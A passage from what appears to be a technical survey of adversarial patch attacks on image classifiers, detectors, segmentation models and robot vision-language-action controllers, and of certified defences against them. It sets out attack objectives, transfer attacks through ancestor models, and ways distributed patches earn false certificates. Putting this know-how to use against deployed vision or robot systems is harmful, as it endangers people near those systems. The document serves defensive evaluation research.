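With cross-entropy alone, R50 and R101 look about equally robust. Adding the attention loss, which draws the transformer's attention to the patch, eliminates almost all of R101's detections but leaves R50 with a score of 21.0. Even a 48×48-pixel patch lowers R101's score to 9.8. Many of COCO's 80 classes can appear only a few times in 100 photographs, so small differences between the rows mean little, but a fall from 54.4 to 2.1 is too large to be due to chance.

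The experiment is striking because the patch mostly leaves the objects themselves untouched. An attacker who may cover an object has a much easier task, since a sticker over a distant pedestrian hides the pedestrian whatever is printed on it. A threat model for detectors therefore has to declare whether the patch may overlap the object. If it may not, the allowed masks depend on the image:

$$M(x)=\{m\in M:\ m\odot o(x)=0\}$$

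Here $o(x)$ is an array with 1 at the pixels of the objects to be protected and 0 elsewhere.

The scoring also needs an overlap rule. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored any detection or true box if the patch covered more than half of it. For example, a box of 80×80 pixels that contains the whole patch is 64% patch and is ignored, while a box of 200×300 pixels that contains the same patch is only 7% patch and counts.

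This rule prevents the attack from getting credit for covering small objects. It also discards any false detection on the patch itself. The rule suits a test of hiding, but it would make a detector look safer than it is if the attacker wanted false alarms.

### The metric decides which failure is visible

Detection metrics use the numbers of correct detections ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and missed objects ($FN$). A detection is correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

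$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is unaffected by false alarms. Average precision reflects both false alarms and missed objects. It measures how precision changes as recall rises when detections are sorted by confidence. Averaging it over classes gives mAP, and COCO's version also averages over a range of overlap thresholds.

If a detector finds eight of the ten traffic lights in a set of images and raises no false alarms, its recall is 0.8 and its average precision is 0.80. If a patch then causes eight false alarms, all with higher confidence than the correct detections, recall stays at 0.8 but average precision, as benchmarks usually calculate it, falls to 0.40. Average precision would stay at 0.80 if the false alarms all had lower confidence than the correct detections.

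Metzen and colleagues found a difference of this kind in a real detector. They attacked YOLOv3, trained to find traffic lights, with a universal patch of 64×64 pixels at random positions, which covered 0.45% of the image. They also tested the training methods from their experiments on Tiny ImageNet. Both metrics are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, patch | mAP, clean | mAP, patch |
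|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Universal adversarial | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Meta adversarial, random starts | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Meta adversarial, image starts | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The patch cuts the standard detector's recall by about a fifth, but it cuts mAP by more than three quarters because it makes the detector report traffic lights that don't exist. A team that measured only recall would find a moderate problem with missed lights and overlook the larger problem with false ones.

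The choice of metric also reverses the order of the three defences. Universal adversarial training has the highest recall under attack but the lowest mAP. The best defence depends on whether missing a red light is worse than detecting one that isn't there, which in turn depends on the car and the road.

Many of the false lights appeared on or near the patch, and they often resembled traffic lights. Lovisotto and colleagues' overlap rule would have removed those that lay mostly on the patch. Arguably, not all of them are errors, because if the optimisation has produced something that looks like a traffic light, a person might briefly mistake it for one too. A benchmark could include a printed picture of a traffic light as a control, just as Brown's group compared their patch with a picture of a toaster.

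### One goal for every pixel or label

A segmentation model gives each pixel its own label, for example "road" or "person". The classification losses then become averages over a set of pixels $\Omega$:

$$J_{\text{untargeted}}=-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\mathrm{CE}(f_i(x'),y_i),\qquad J_{\text{targeted}}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\mathrm{CE}(f_i(x'),t_i)$$

For a segmentation model, the target is a whole map of labels. It may be the map of a completely different street, as in the attacks by Mummadi and colleagues, or the true map with one pedestrian relabeled as road.

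The true label of the pixels under the patch is unclear, since a sticker on the road could count as road or as something lying on it. Leaving those pixels out of $\Omega$ avoids the question and counts only the damage the attack does elsewhere. Anyone designing a certified defence for segmentation has to make the same choice.

Accuracy averaged over all pixels can hide the most dangerous failure. In a 1,024×2,048-pixel street image, a pedestrian who fills a 50×100-pixel rectangle takes up 0.24% of the image. If a patch relabels the pedestrian as road and changes nothing else, pixel accuracy falls only from, say, 95.0% to 94.8%. An attacker who wants this result would restrict $\Omega$ to the pedestrian's pixels, and an evaluator worried about it should do the same.

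A multi-label classifier reports which classes appear somewhere in the image, without locating them. Jacob and colleagues write its output as a string of zeros and ones, one for each of $c$ classes, so there are $2^c$ possible outputs. They point out that a patch can delete labels, add false ones, or do both. If $q_i$ is the probability that class $i$ is present, a targeted attack on the string $t$ minimises

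$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big[t_i\log q_i+(1-t_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $t$ with the true string $y$ and reverses the sign.

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1. In an ordinary classifier, making "person" less likely makes another class more likely, but here the model can return an empty list. If an image contains two of 80 classes, an empty list is still right about the other 78, or 97.5%. Jacob and colleagues therefore measure performance by the number of correct labels that remain, and use precision and recall to account for the rest.

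The top-$k$ goal that Zhou and colleagues study also has a simple margin. For the attack to push the true label out of the list, at least $k$ other labels must have higher scores. The attacker can therefore minimise

$$J_k(x')=z_y-\big(k\text{-th largest } z_c \text{ among } c\neq y\big)$$

which for $k=1$ is the ordinary untargeted margin and, like it, is negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. Suppose the true label has a score of 5 and the others have 4, 3 and 1. The margin is 1 for $k=1$ and 4 for $k=3$, because all three of the other labels now have to overtake the true one.

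This goal is too narrow for some uses. Zhou and colleagues mention apps that identify medicinal herbs from a photograph, where a patch might put a toxic herb at the top of the list. If the app shows two results and the correct herb is still second, the top-2 attack has failed, but the user may still pick the toxic herb. A defender of such an app would want to know how often a harmful label enters the list, as well as how often the correct one leaves it.

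### Writing a goal for a robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and outputs an action for the robot. A typical action has seven numbers for each arm: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The robot carries out the action, the cameras take new images, and the model outputs the next action.

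Let $x_n$ be the image at step $n$, $u$ the instruction and $a_n$ the correct action. Over $L$ steps, the two goals become

$$J_{\text{untargeted}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big\lVert f(A(x_n,p,m),u)-a_n\big\rVert^2,\qquad J_{\text{targeted}}=\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big\lVert f(A(x_n,p,m),u)-a^{\star}\big\rVert^2$$

The untargeted attacker wants the robot's action to be as far from the correct one as possible, while the targeted attacker wants the robot to perform a chosen action $a^{\star}$, such as standing still. Some models output each number in the action from a fixed list of values, as a language model outputs a word from its vocabulary. The attacker can then use cross-entropy instead of the squared distance.

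For a classifier, the untargeted goal is easier, but for a robot the targeted goal can be easier to specify. The untargeted loss requires a correct action for every image, which someone has to record or compute. A targeted attack can use "don't move" as the target for every image, and a robot that never moves fails nearly every task.

Both losses are computed on recorded images, so they can't capture how an action changes what the camera sees next. A small early error may grow, or the model may correct it when later images show the hand in the wrong place. Researchers therefore test the finished patch on complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and count how many fail.

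### Four threat models from 2026

Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to one VLA model and no access to the models under attack. Their patch must make any robot fail at any task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, a targeted attack whose patches look like ordinary pictures. In one version, the attacker sees only the actions the model returns.

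In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker watches the beginning of a task, makes a patch for it and can't change the patch afterwards. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) print their pattern on a sphere with a radius of 3 cm and leave the sphere in the robot's workspace.

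| | Access | Images used to make the patch | Placement | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Full access to a substitute model | Scenes from many tasks | One region, 5% of the image | Task failure |
| Han and colleagues | Full access, or actions only | Frames from many rollouts | In the camera's view, in varying positions | A chosen action |
| Wang and colleagues | Queries and internal information | First 10 to 40 frames of the attacked rollout | Chosen once, then fixed | Task failure |
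| Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | Repeated simulated rollouts | Random, visible to at least two cameras | Deviation and task failure |

None of these attackers is the weakest in every column. Wang and colleagues' attacker sees the fewest images, but those images show the scene under attack, and the method uses the model's attention maps and gradients. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, though it is closer to white-box access than the name suggests. Yang and colleagues' attacker can't look inside the model but can run it repeatedly in a simulator. Optimising the sphere took about a week on one graphics processor.

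The sphere also changes how the patch appears in the image. The robot in that study has three cameras, and each captures a different part of the pattern at a different size. The attacker chooses one texture, and the geometry of the scene determines the mask and the visible content separately for each camera.

### Attacking a model through its ancestor

Companies often build a robot controller by fine-tuning a public general model on their own tasks. An attacker may have the public model but not the controller. Fu and colleagues included this case in their cross-domain test. They made a patch with the public model OpenVLA-7B, using images of real robots. They then tested it on 12 models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tasks. Four of the 12 were OpenVLA models trained for those groups. The other eight had different architectures, UniVLA and CronusVLA.

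The table shows the percentage of rollouts that failed, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

| Models under attack | No patch | Random noise | Picture of a robot arm | Fu and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6 | 31.9 | 50.1 | 99.8 |
| UniVLA | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 73.5 |
| CronusVLA | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 17.8 |

An attacker needed only access to the ancestor model to defeat the specialised OpenVLA models almost every time. Fu and colleagues emphasise the average failure rate over all 12 models, 63.7%, as evidence that the patch transfers between architectures. The patch does transfer to UniVLA, although one of the four UniVLA models failed only 17.8% of the time, but it has little effect on CronusVLA.

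Fu and colleagues leave actions out of the loss for this patch because VLA models encode actions differently, and they argue that a patch optimised on one model's actions fits that model too closely. They instead make the real arm less recognisable to the model and the patch more like an arm, reasoning that a model has to find its own arm before it can plan a movement. The unoptimised picture of an arm supports this idea. It doubled OpenVLA's failure rate and, averaged over all 12 models, did better than every older attack in this test.

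Han and colleagues ran a similar test in which the attacker could only query the ancestor for actions, and the specialised OpenVLA models failed in 79.3% of rollouts. The two papers give very different results for an older attack called UADA. Han and colleagues report that a UADA patch made on the ancestor caused every rollout to fail. In Fu and colleagues' test, two versions of UADA caused failure rates between 27% and 51%, hardly higher than with random noise. The unattacked OpenVLA models were about equally reliable in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the patch's size, its placement or the optimisation.

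### What counts as a successful attack on a robot

Han and colleagues try to make the robot perform a target action, but they define attack success as task failure. An arm that freezes as intended and an arm that knocks over the cup therefore both count as successes. To measure the targeted goal, they add a second metric, attack precision, which is the share of steps at which the robot performs the target action. This metric also needs a baseline, because a robot may sometimes perform that action, such as moving forward, without any patch.

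Failure rates need a baseline even more. Han and colleagues report how often OpenVLA failed without a patch and with an ordinary picture in place of the adversarial patch. The table compares these rates, in per cent, with those under two attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's actions. The attacker could query OpenVLA models trained on the simulator's tasks.

| Tasks | No patch | Ordinary picture | Older attack | DURA |
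|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | 11.6 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 96.0 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 68.0 |
| Long | 46.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Average | 23.5 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 86.0 |

The older attack's average of 42.3% is only 2.8 percentage points above the 39.5% that an ordinary picture reaches, and on two of the four groups the ordinary picture does more damage. DURA clearly does more than distract the model, but on the long tasks only 13 of its 80 percentage points go beyond the effect of the picture. It also needs many queries, with a default budget of 100 updates at 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 for one patch. An attacker could manage that with a private copy of the model but hardly with someone else's robot.

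Han and colleagues tested the printed patch on a real Franka arm. The robot stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed its task when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, though it comes from only one task, putting bread in a basket.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, attack success on OpenVLA, averaged over the four groups of tasks, rose from 58.7% with 10 observed frames to 72.7% with 20 and 81.0% with 30, then leveled off at 80.7% with 40. Watching longer gives the attacker more information but leaves less of the task to disrupt, because the patch goes in only after the observation ends.

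With a printed patch 18 cm on each side, success rates on two real tasks fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8%, over 50 attempts each. Wang and colleagues don't report attempts with an ordinary picture of the same size. Han and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a picture might have caused some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

The sphere lowered the average success rates of two other VLA models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks. In complex scenes, success fell to about 2% for both. Those scenes include clutter and changing light, which make the tasks harder even without a sphere, so the attack can't account for the whole drop.

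### When the robot deviates but finishes the task

A robot under attack may take a strange route and still put the bread in the basket. Such an attack does not raise the failure rate, but two of the 2026 papers use metrics that count it as a partial success.

Wang and colleagues' normalised score is 1 if the task fails. If the robot finishes, the score is the share of the spare time that the attack used up:

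$$\frac{\max(0,\ L_{\text{attack}}-L_{\text{benign}})}{L_{\max}+1-L_{\text{benign}}}$$

The three values of $L$ are the number of steps with the patch, the number without it, and the maximum allowed. If a task takes 100 steps without the patch and 160 with it, and the limit is 220, the score is 60/121, or about 0.50.

With 10 observed frames, UADA made only 12.0% of the long tasks fail, but its normalised score was 73.3%. If both figures cover the same rollouts, the robots that finished had used about 70% of their spare time on average. The 12.0% is puzzling because Fu and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails 45.2% of the long tasks without a patch. Wang and colleagues may have left out rollouts that fail even without one.

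Yang and colleagues measure the distance between the hand's positions with and without the sphere at each step, then average it over the task. They divide this average by the straight-line distance between the hand's starting and final positions in the clean run. If the hand ends near where it started in that run, the divisor is close to zero, and even a small deviation produces a very large score.

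Deviation alone is a weak sign of failure, because most tasks can be done in many ways. A hand that approaches a cup from the left instead of the right has deviated a long way but can still complete the task. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction about their loss, part of which steers the hand onto sharply curved paths. They describe this curvature as a practical surrogate for task failure, not a direct measure of it.

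Yet a rollout that finishes the task can still be harmful. A success criterion such as "the book is in the caddy" covers only the result, not how the arm moved along the way. A delay of a few seconds may be costly on a factory line, and a sudden swing of the arm is dangerous near people, even if the book ends up in the right place.

Zhang and colleagues use a set of acceptable outputs for classifiers, and the same approach can be applied to robot controllers by replacing labels with whole movements, or rollouts. Let $B$ be the set of rollouts that the defender considers bad. It might include every rollout that fails, takes more than twice the normal time, exceeds a safe force or enters a space reserved for people. The attack succeeds if the rollout is in $B$, and deviation from the correct action is then only a surrogate loss that helps the attacker produce such a rollout.

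Such a set has to be written for a particular robot and workplace, which makes results harder to compare between laboratories. The failure rate is easier to use across laboratories, but neither it nor these papers' measures of delay, deviation and matching actions would show whether the arm hit anyone.

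## What a certified defence proves about a perturbation set

A failed attack leaves open whether a model is robust on an image. A certified defence settles the question for some images with an argument that covers every allowed patch at once. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the guarantee is

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

where $D$ is the defended model and $S(x)$ contains every image the attacker can produce from $x$. The loss, the optimiser and the attacker's knowledge don't appear in this statement, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It rules out every wrong label, and therefore every targeted attack too.

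Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the defence can prove this. For the same images and the same perturbation set,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any particular attack}$$

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) turned to proofs after breaking two earlier defences that clean up an image before classifying it. One of them, local gradient smoothing, dampens areas where pixel values change sharply. With 42×42 patches on ImageNet, its accuracy was 78% against attacks that didn't account for the smoothing and 14% against attacks that did.

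Their own defence, based on interval bound propagation, had a certified accuracy of 24.9% on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, and its accuracy under an attack was 29.1%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, subject to sampling error because they attacked only 400 images. The defence also reduced clean accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 66.5% for an undefended model.

An image without a certificate may still be safe. Most proof methods assume more damage than any real patch could do, so they fail to certify some images that no attacker could exploit.

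The proof also starts from the clean image and its true label. A system in use has neither, because it receives only an image that someone may already have attacked. Certified accuracy is therefore an estimate from a labelled test set, like ordinary accuracy. If it is 60%, the system should correctly classify about 60% of similar new images under any attack the threat model allows, but nobody can tell which ones.

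### Recovering the answer or raising an alert

The guarantee above is called certified recovery, because the defence returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection also allows the defence to raise an alert instead:

$$D(x') \in \{y, \text{alert}\} \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

A system that always raises an alert would satisfy this condition, so an image should count as certified only if the system also labels its clean version correctly without an alert. Minority Reports (McCoyd et al.) offers this kind of guarantee.

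A detection guarantee is easier to prove, but it still lets an attacker trigger alerts at will. That may be acceptable when a person can take over, but a driverless car has nobody to alert.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) compared its recovery defence with Minority Reports on ImageNet, using the same masks and a square patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% at its most cautious setting. When both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified about 60% of the images. At that setting, PatchCleanser gave the stronger guarantee with no apparent loss of accuracy.

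### Voting over small regions

Like PatchGuard, Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert defence uses a network that collects evidence from small windows of the image, called receptive fields. At each location, the network gives every class a vote of 0 or 1, and it predicts the class with the most votes. Because no vote can exceed 1, a patch cannot outweigh the rest of the image with one enormous score.

A patch can change only the votes whose receptive fields overlap it. For a patch with side $a$, receptive fields with side $r$ and a spacing of $s$ pixels between neighbouring fields, the number of affected votes along one side is at most

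$$\left\lceil \frac{a+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

as Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, explain. With a 5×5 patch, 7×7 receptive fields and a spacing of one pixel, this gives 11 votes per side, or 121 of the 1,024 votes on a CIFAR-10 image.

Let $V(m)$ be the set of votes that a patch with mask $m$ can affect, and let $v_{k,c}$ be 1 if location $k$ votes for class $c$. In the worst case, the attacker removes every affected vote from the true class and gives a rival class a vote at all of those locations. The rival then leads by $|V(m)|$ votes there. The true class still wins if its lead among the unaffected votes is larger:

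$$\sum_{k\notin V(m)} \big(v_{k,y}-v_{k,c}\big) \;>\; |V(m)| \qquad \text{for every } c\neq y \text{ and every } m\in M$$

Suppose 100 locations each vote for one of two classes, and a patch at one position affects 25 of those votes. Outside the patch, the true class has 52 votes and its rival has 23. This position passes because the true class leads by 29, which is more than the 25 votes the patch affects. Even if the rival got all 25, it would have only 48.

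A coarser test uses only the total lead. Changing one vote can reduce that lead by 2, by moving the vote from the true class to the rival. The test therefore requires a total lead of more than $2|V(m)|$, which is 50 votes here. If the affected votes were originally split 12 to 13, the totals are 64 and 36, a lead of 28. The image fails this test even though the patch can't change the result.

The condition has to hold at every allowed position. Suppose that at another position the 25 affected votes were originally split 15 to 10. Among the other votes, the true class leads 49 to 26, a margin of 23, which is less than 25. The image gets no certificate, because the attacker could choose that position.

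On CIFAR-10, BagCert had a clean accuracy of 86% and a certified accuracy of 60% against 5×5 patches. It certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds on one GPU. The coarser test, which Metzen and Yatsura trace to earlier work by Levine and Feizi, gave a certified accuracy about 3 percentage points lower for the same models and patches, so the difference comes entirely from the proof.

Votes based on larger windows are usually more accurate, but a patch affects more of them. The windows' shape also matters. Levine and Feizi's fastest method classifies narrow vertical strips of the image, and a wide, flat patch can touch nearly all of them. The method's certified accuracy fell to almost zero for 24-pixel patches arranged in one row or in two rows of 12. BagCert certified at least 40% of the images for every 24-pixel rectangle that Metzen and Yatsura tried.

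### Hiding the patch under a mask

PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image and classifies what remains, so it works with any classifier. Here a "cover" means a square that the defence blanks out, to distinguish it from the attacker's mask $m$. A set of covers $\mathcal{H}$ is large enough if at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is:

$$\text{for every } m\in M \text{ there is an } h\in\mathcal{H} \text{ with } h_i \ge m_i \text{ at every pixel } i$$

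Here $h$ is 1 at the pixels the cover blanks out and 0 elsewhere.

To find the necessary cover size, consider a single row of pixels numbered from 0. The covers have side $w$ and start $s$ pixels apart, and the patch has side $a$. A patch that starts at pixel $s-1$ is one pixel too far left for the second cover, so the first cover has to hide it. This patch ends at pixel $s+a-2$, and the first cover ends at pixel $w-1$. The smallest cover that works therefore has side

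$$w = a+s-1$$

For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, covers that start 33 pixels apart need a side of 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels. Along each axis, they start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to stay inside the image. Six positions along each axis give 36 covers, PatchCleanser's default number.

One round of covering isn't enough to recover the label. The cover that hides the patch may give the right answer while the other 35 all give the attacker's label, and the defence doesn't know which one to trust. PatchCleanser therefore works as follows:

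1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 covers. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each cover whose prediction differs from the most common one and adds every possible second cover. If all the predictions with that first cover now agree, it returns their label.
3. If no first cover passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

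Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the true label if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of covers, including two copies of the same cover. Let $h^*$ be a cover that hides the patch. Applying $h^*$ to the attacked image gives the same result as applying it to the clean image, so the model classifies it correctly.

At least one first-round prediction is therefore right, so a unanimous first round gives the true label. In the second round, a first cover with a wrong label always fails the test, because adding $h^*$ hides the patch and restores the true label. If the most common first-round label is wrong, $h^*$ is one of the covers that disagree with it. Every prediction under $h^*$ and a second cover is right, so PatchCleanser returns the true label before it reaches the third step.

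Certifying an image means checking 666 altered copies of the clean image, 36 with one cover and 630 with two. These checks replace a search over every position and content of the patch, and they don't require running an attack.

### What larger patches and second patches cost

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against 32×32 patches. The undefended transformer's clean accuracy was 84.8%.

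A larger patch doesn't require more covers, because the defence can make each one larger. But larger covers hide more of the object, so fewer images keep the right label under every pair:

| Patch | Cover | Share of the image under one cover | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 64×64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 90×90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 130×130 | 34% | 20.5% |

The number of patches affects the amount of computation more. To hide two patches, the defence needs combinations of two covers, and a certificate requires correct predictions under combinations of up to four. With 36 covers, there are 58,905 combinations of four.

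Even for one patch, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image in its most accurate setting, while BagCert took 14. *PATCHCURE* combines the two approaches. It runs a network with small receptive fields once, then applies double masking to the intermediate output, so the early layers don't have to run again for every cover. Xiang and colleagues report that its fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended model, with certified accuracy at least 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences.

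*CertMask* is designed to avoid the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least $k$ of them hide the patch completely, wherever it is, and the main experiments use $k=6$. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

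These two figures may not represent equally strong guarantees. The four theorems in *CertMask* concern how the masks cover the patch, and none proves that the rule for choosing a label returns the true one. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the right label, while a seventh leaves a sliver of the patch visible but also gives the right label. The true label appears seven times, so the rule for a label that appears exactly six times doesn't apply. The defence then returns the most common label, which the attacker may control.

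If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, full coverage proves that an attack can't make all the predictions agree on a wrong label. That is enough for detection but not for recovery. The reported 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached for detection.

The claimed gain in speed depends on the number of masks. *CertMask* describes its computation as proportional to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But the formula in *CertMask* gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this experiment, while PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions when they all agree and at most 1,296 when they don't.

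### Certificates for individual pixels

In segmentation, a certificate can apply to each pixel separately. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) hide parts of the image, use a model to reconstruct them, and pass the results to an ordinary segmentation model. The reconstruction is necessary because the hidden pixels need labels too.

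Their most successful method for recovery divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five versions, each showing a different fifth of the columns. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If a pixel has the same label in all five versions before the attack, it keeps that label in at least three under attack, and a majority vote returns it.

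For detection, the defence masks one wide column of the image at a time, so that at least one masked version contains no part of the patch. It outputs the ordinary segmentation and raises an alert for any pixel that is labelled differently in any masked version.

The table shows results, in percent, for the BEiT-B segmentation model on 2,000 street, indoor and other scenes from the ADE20K dataset. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the predicted areas match the true ones, averaged over classes. Certified recall is the share of a class's pixels that are certified and correct, also averaged over classes.

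| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.55 | 46.22 |
| mIoU on clean images | 53.08 | 24.92 |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.33 | 41.26 |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.55 | 12.98 |
| False alerts on correctly labelled clean pixels | 20.04 | – |

Recovery cuts mIoU by more than half even without an attack, because each version shows only a fifth of the scene. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises a false alert for one in five correctly labelled pixels. Yatsura and colleagues warn that the two kinds of certificate aren't comparable, and the patch sizes also differ.

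The pixel average also obscures weak performance on small objects. In recovery, certified recall is 41% for large classes such as road and sky but only 13% over all classes. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a small object cannot be recovered when a patch covers it entirely.

### Patches with other shapes

All these proofs depend on the set of allowed masks, each of which is usually a single square or rectangle of a known maximum size. A certificate for 5×5 squares also covers any shape that fits inside such a square, but not a line of 25 pixels.

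Chiang and colleagues took models trained to resist square patches and computed new certificates for other shapes. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. The shapes have the same number of pixels as the square, except for some rectangles, which have slightly more.

| Dataset and pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
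| MNIST, 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

They describe the results as surprisingly good, which seems fair for diamonds and parallelograms. But certified accuracy on MNIST falls by 27 percentage points when a 25-pixel line replaces the square. MNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, so such a line can cross a whole digit. The training evidently helped with some other shapes, but each shape still needed its own proof.

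PatchCleanser can include many patch shapes in a single certificate. On a 224×224 image, six rectangles are enough to contain every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, or 501 pixels: 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. For example, a patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 rectangle. The defence then makes covers for all six rectangles.

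Xiang and colleagues tested this defence, and a version for two patches, on 500 images from each dataset. The table shows certified accuracy as a percentage. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

| Allowed patches | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 96.6 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 91.8 | 49.8 | 82.6 |
| One 2% square | 95.6 | 63.2 | 91.2 |
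| Two 1% squares | 89.2 | 45.8 | 76.6 |

On ImageNet, allowing any rectangle lowers certified accuracy by about 18 percentage points, even though the patch is no larger in area. Splitting a 2% square into two separate squares lowers it by about 17 points. A paper that reports only "a 2% patch" therefore omits details of shape and number that can matter more than whether the patch is 1% or 2%.

### Patches outside the assumed set

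Research presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024 found that distributed patches, made of pieces in several places, can receive false certificates, meaning that the defence certifies a wrong label as robust.

Double masking shows how this can happen. Suppose someone runs the certification check on an incoming image and uses the predicted label because the true one is unknown. If the pieces of the patch are far apart, a pair of covers hides only some of them. If the remaining pieces still cause the same wrong prediction under every pair, all 666 predictions agree and the image passes the check.

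Defenders can reply that the theorem still holds, because it assumes a clean image, its true label and a patch that a single cover can hide, and none of these conditions is met here. By the standard of Carlini et al., an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute a claim made within it.

When the check is used as a live safety signal, a pass on an image of unknown origin shows only that the prediction stays the same under the covers. It shows that the label is right only if the clean image would also have passed with its true label and the attacker stayed within the assumed perturbation set.

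A certificate can cover scattered pixels if the perturbation set includes them. Chiang and colleagues also certified models against changes to any $k$ pixels, using the $k$ largest weights to bound how much those pixels could change each value in the first layer. With $k=10$, certified accuracy was 86.8% on MNIST and 25.6% on CIFAR-10. This guarantee covers every arrangement of ten pixels, but it doesn't cover a 5×5 patch, which has 25.

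Even a small error in the assumed patch size, such as the extra column that resizing can add, may invalidate a proof. It is safer to assume a larger patch, and Xiang and colleagues found that doing so hardly affected clean accuracy. Certified accuracy fell gradually as the assumed size grew, but it still exceeded that of earlier defences when the assumed area was four times the real one.

### Defences without a known patch size

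No certificate can do without a size limit altogether, but a defence doesn't always need to know the limit when it classifies an image.

BagCert counts votes the same way for every patch size and uses the size only in the proof. Suppose the true class leads by 300 votes on a CIFAR-10 image, with 7×7 receptive fields. A 6×6 patch affects at most 12² = 144 votes and can reduce the lead by at most 288, so it can't change the label. A 7×7 patch affects up to 169 votes and could reduce the lead by 338, so the coarser test no longer gives a guarantee. The largest patch size that can be certified for the same model can therefore differ between images. Metzen and Yatsura found that one version of BagCert gave useful certified accuracy for patches up to 10×10 pixels.

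Other defences, such as *Concept-Based Masking* and PAD, look for suspicious regions without assuming an exact patch size. They can respond to patches that a fixed set of covers would miss, but the evidence for them is their accuracy under particular attacks, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. If a system's designers can't limit the patch size in advance, such a defence may still be more useful than a proof that covers only patches smaller than an attacker might use.

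### Comparing certified figures

Two certified accuracies are directly comparable if they use the same test images, the same perturbation set and the same kind of guarantee. Small differences in the share of the image a patch covers may not matter much. On ImageNet, Metzen and Yatsura tested BagCert with 32×32 patches on 224×224 images and compared it with a method tested with 42×42 patches on 299×299 images. The patches cover 2.04% and 1.97% of the image, respectively, so the comparison is reasonable.

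Two threat models can allow patches of the same percentage size and still differ. PatchCleanser enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, where a 2.4% patch measures about 35×35. Enlarging an image with a 5×5 patch in the original file would spread the patch slightly beyond that square, so a certificate for 2.4% patches on the enlarged image doesn't strictly cover the original 5×5 patch.

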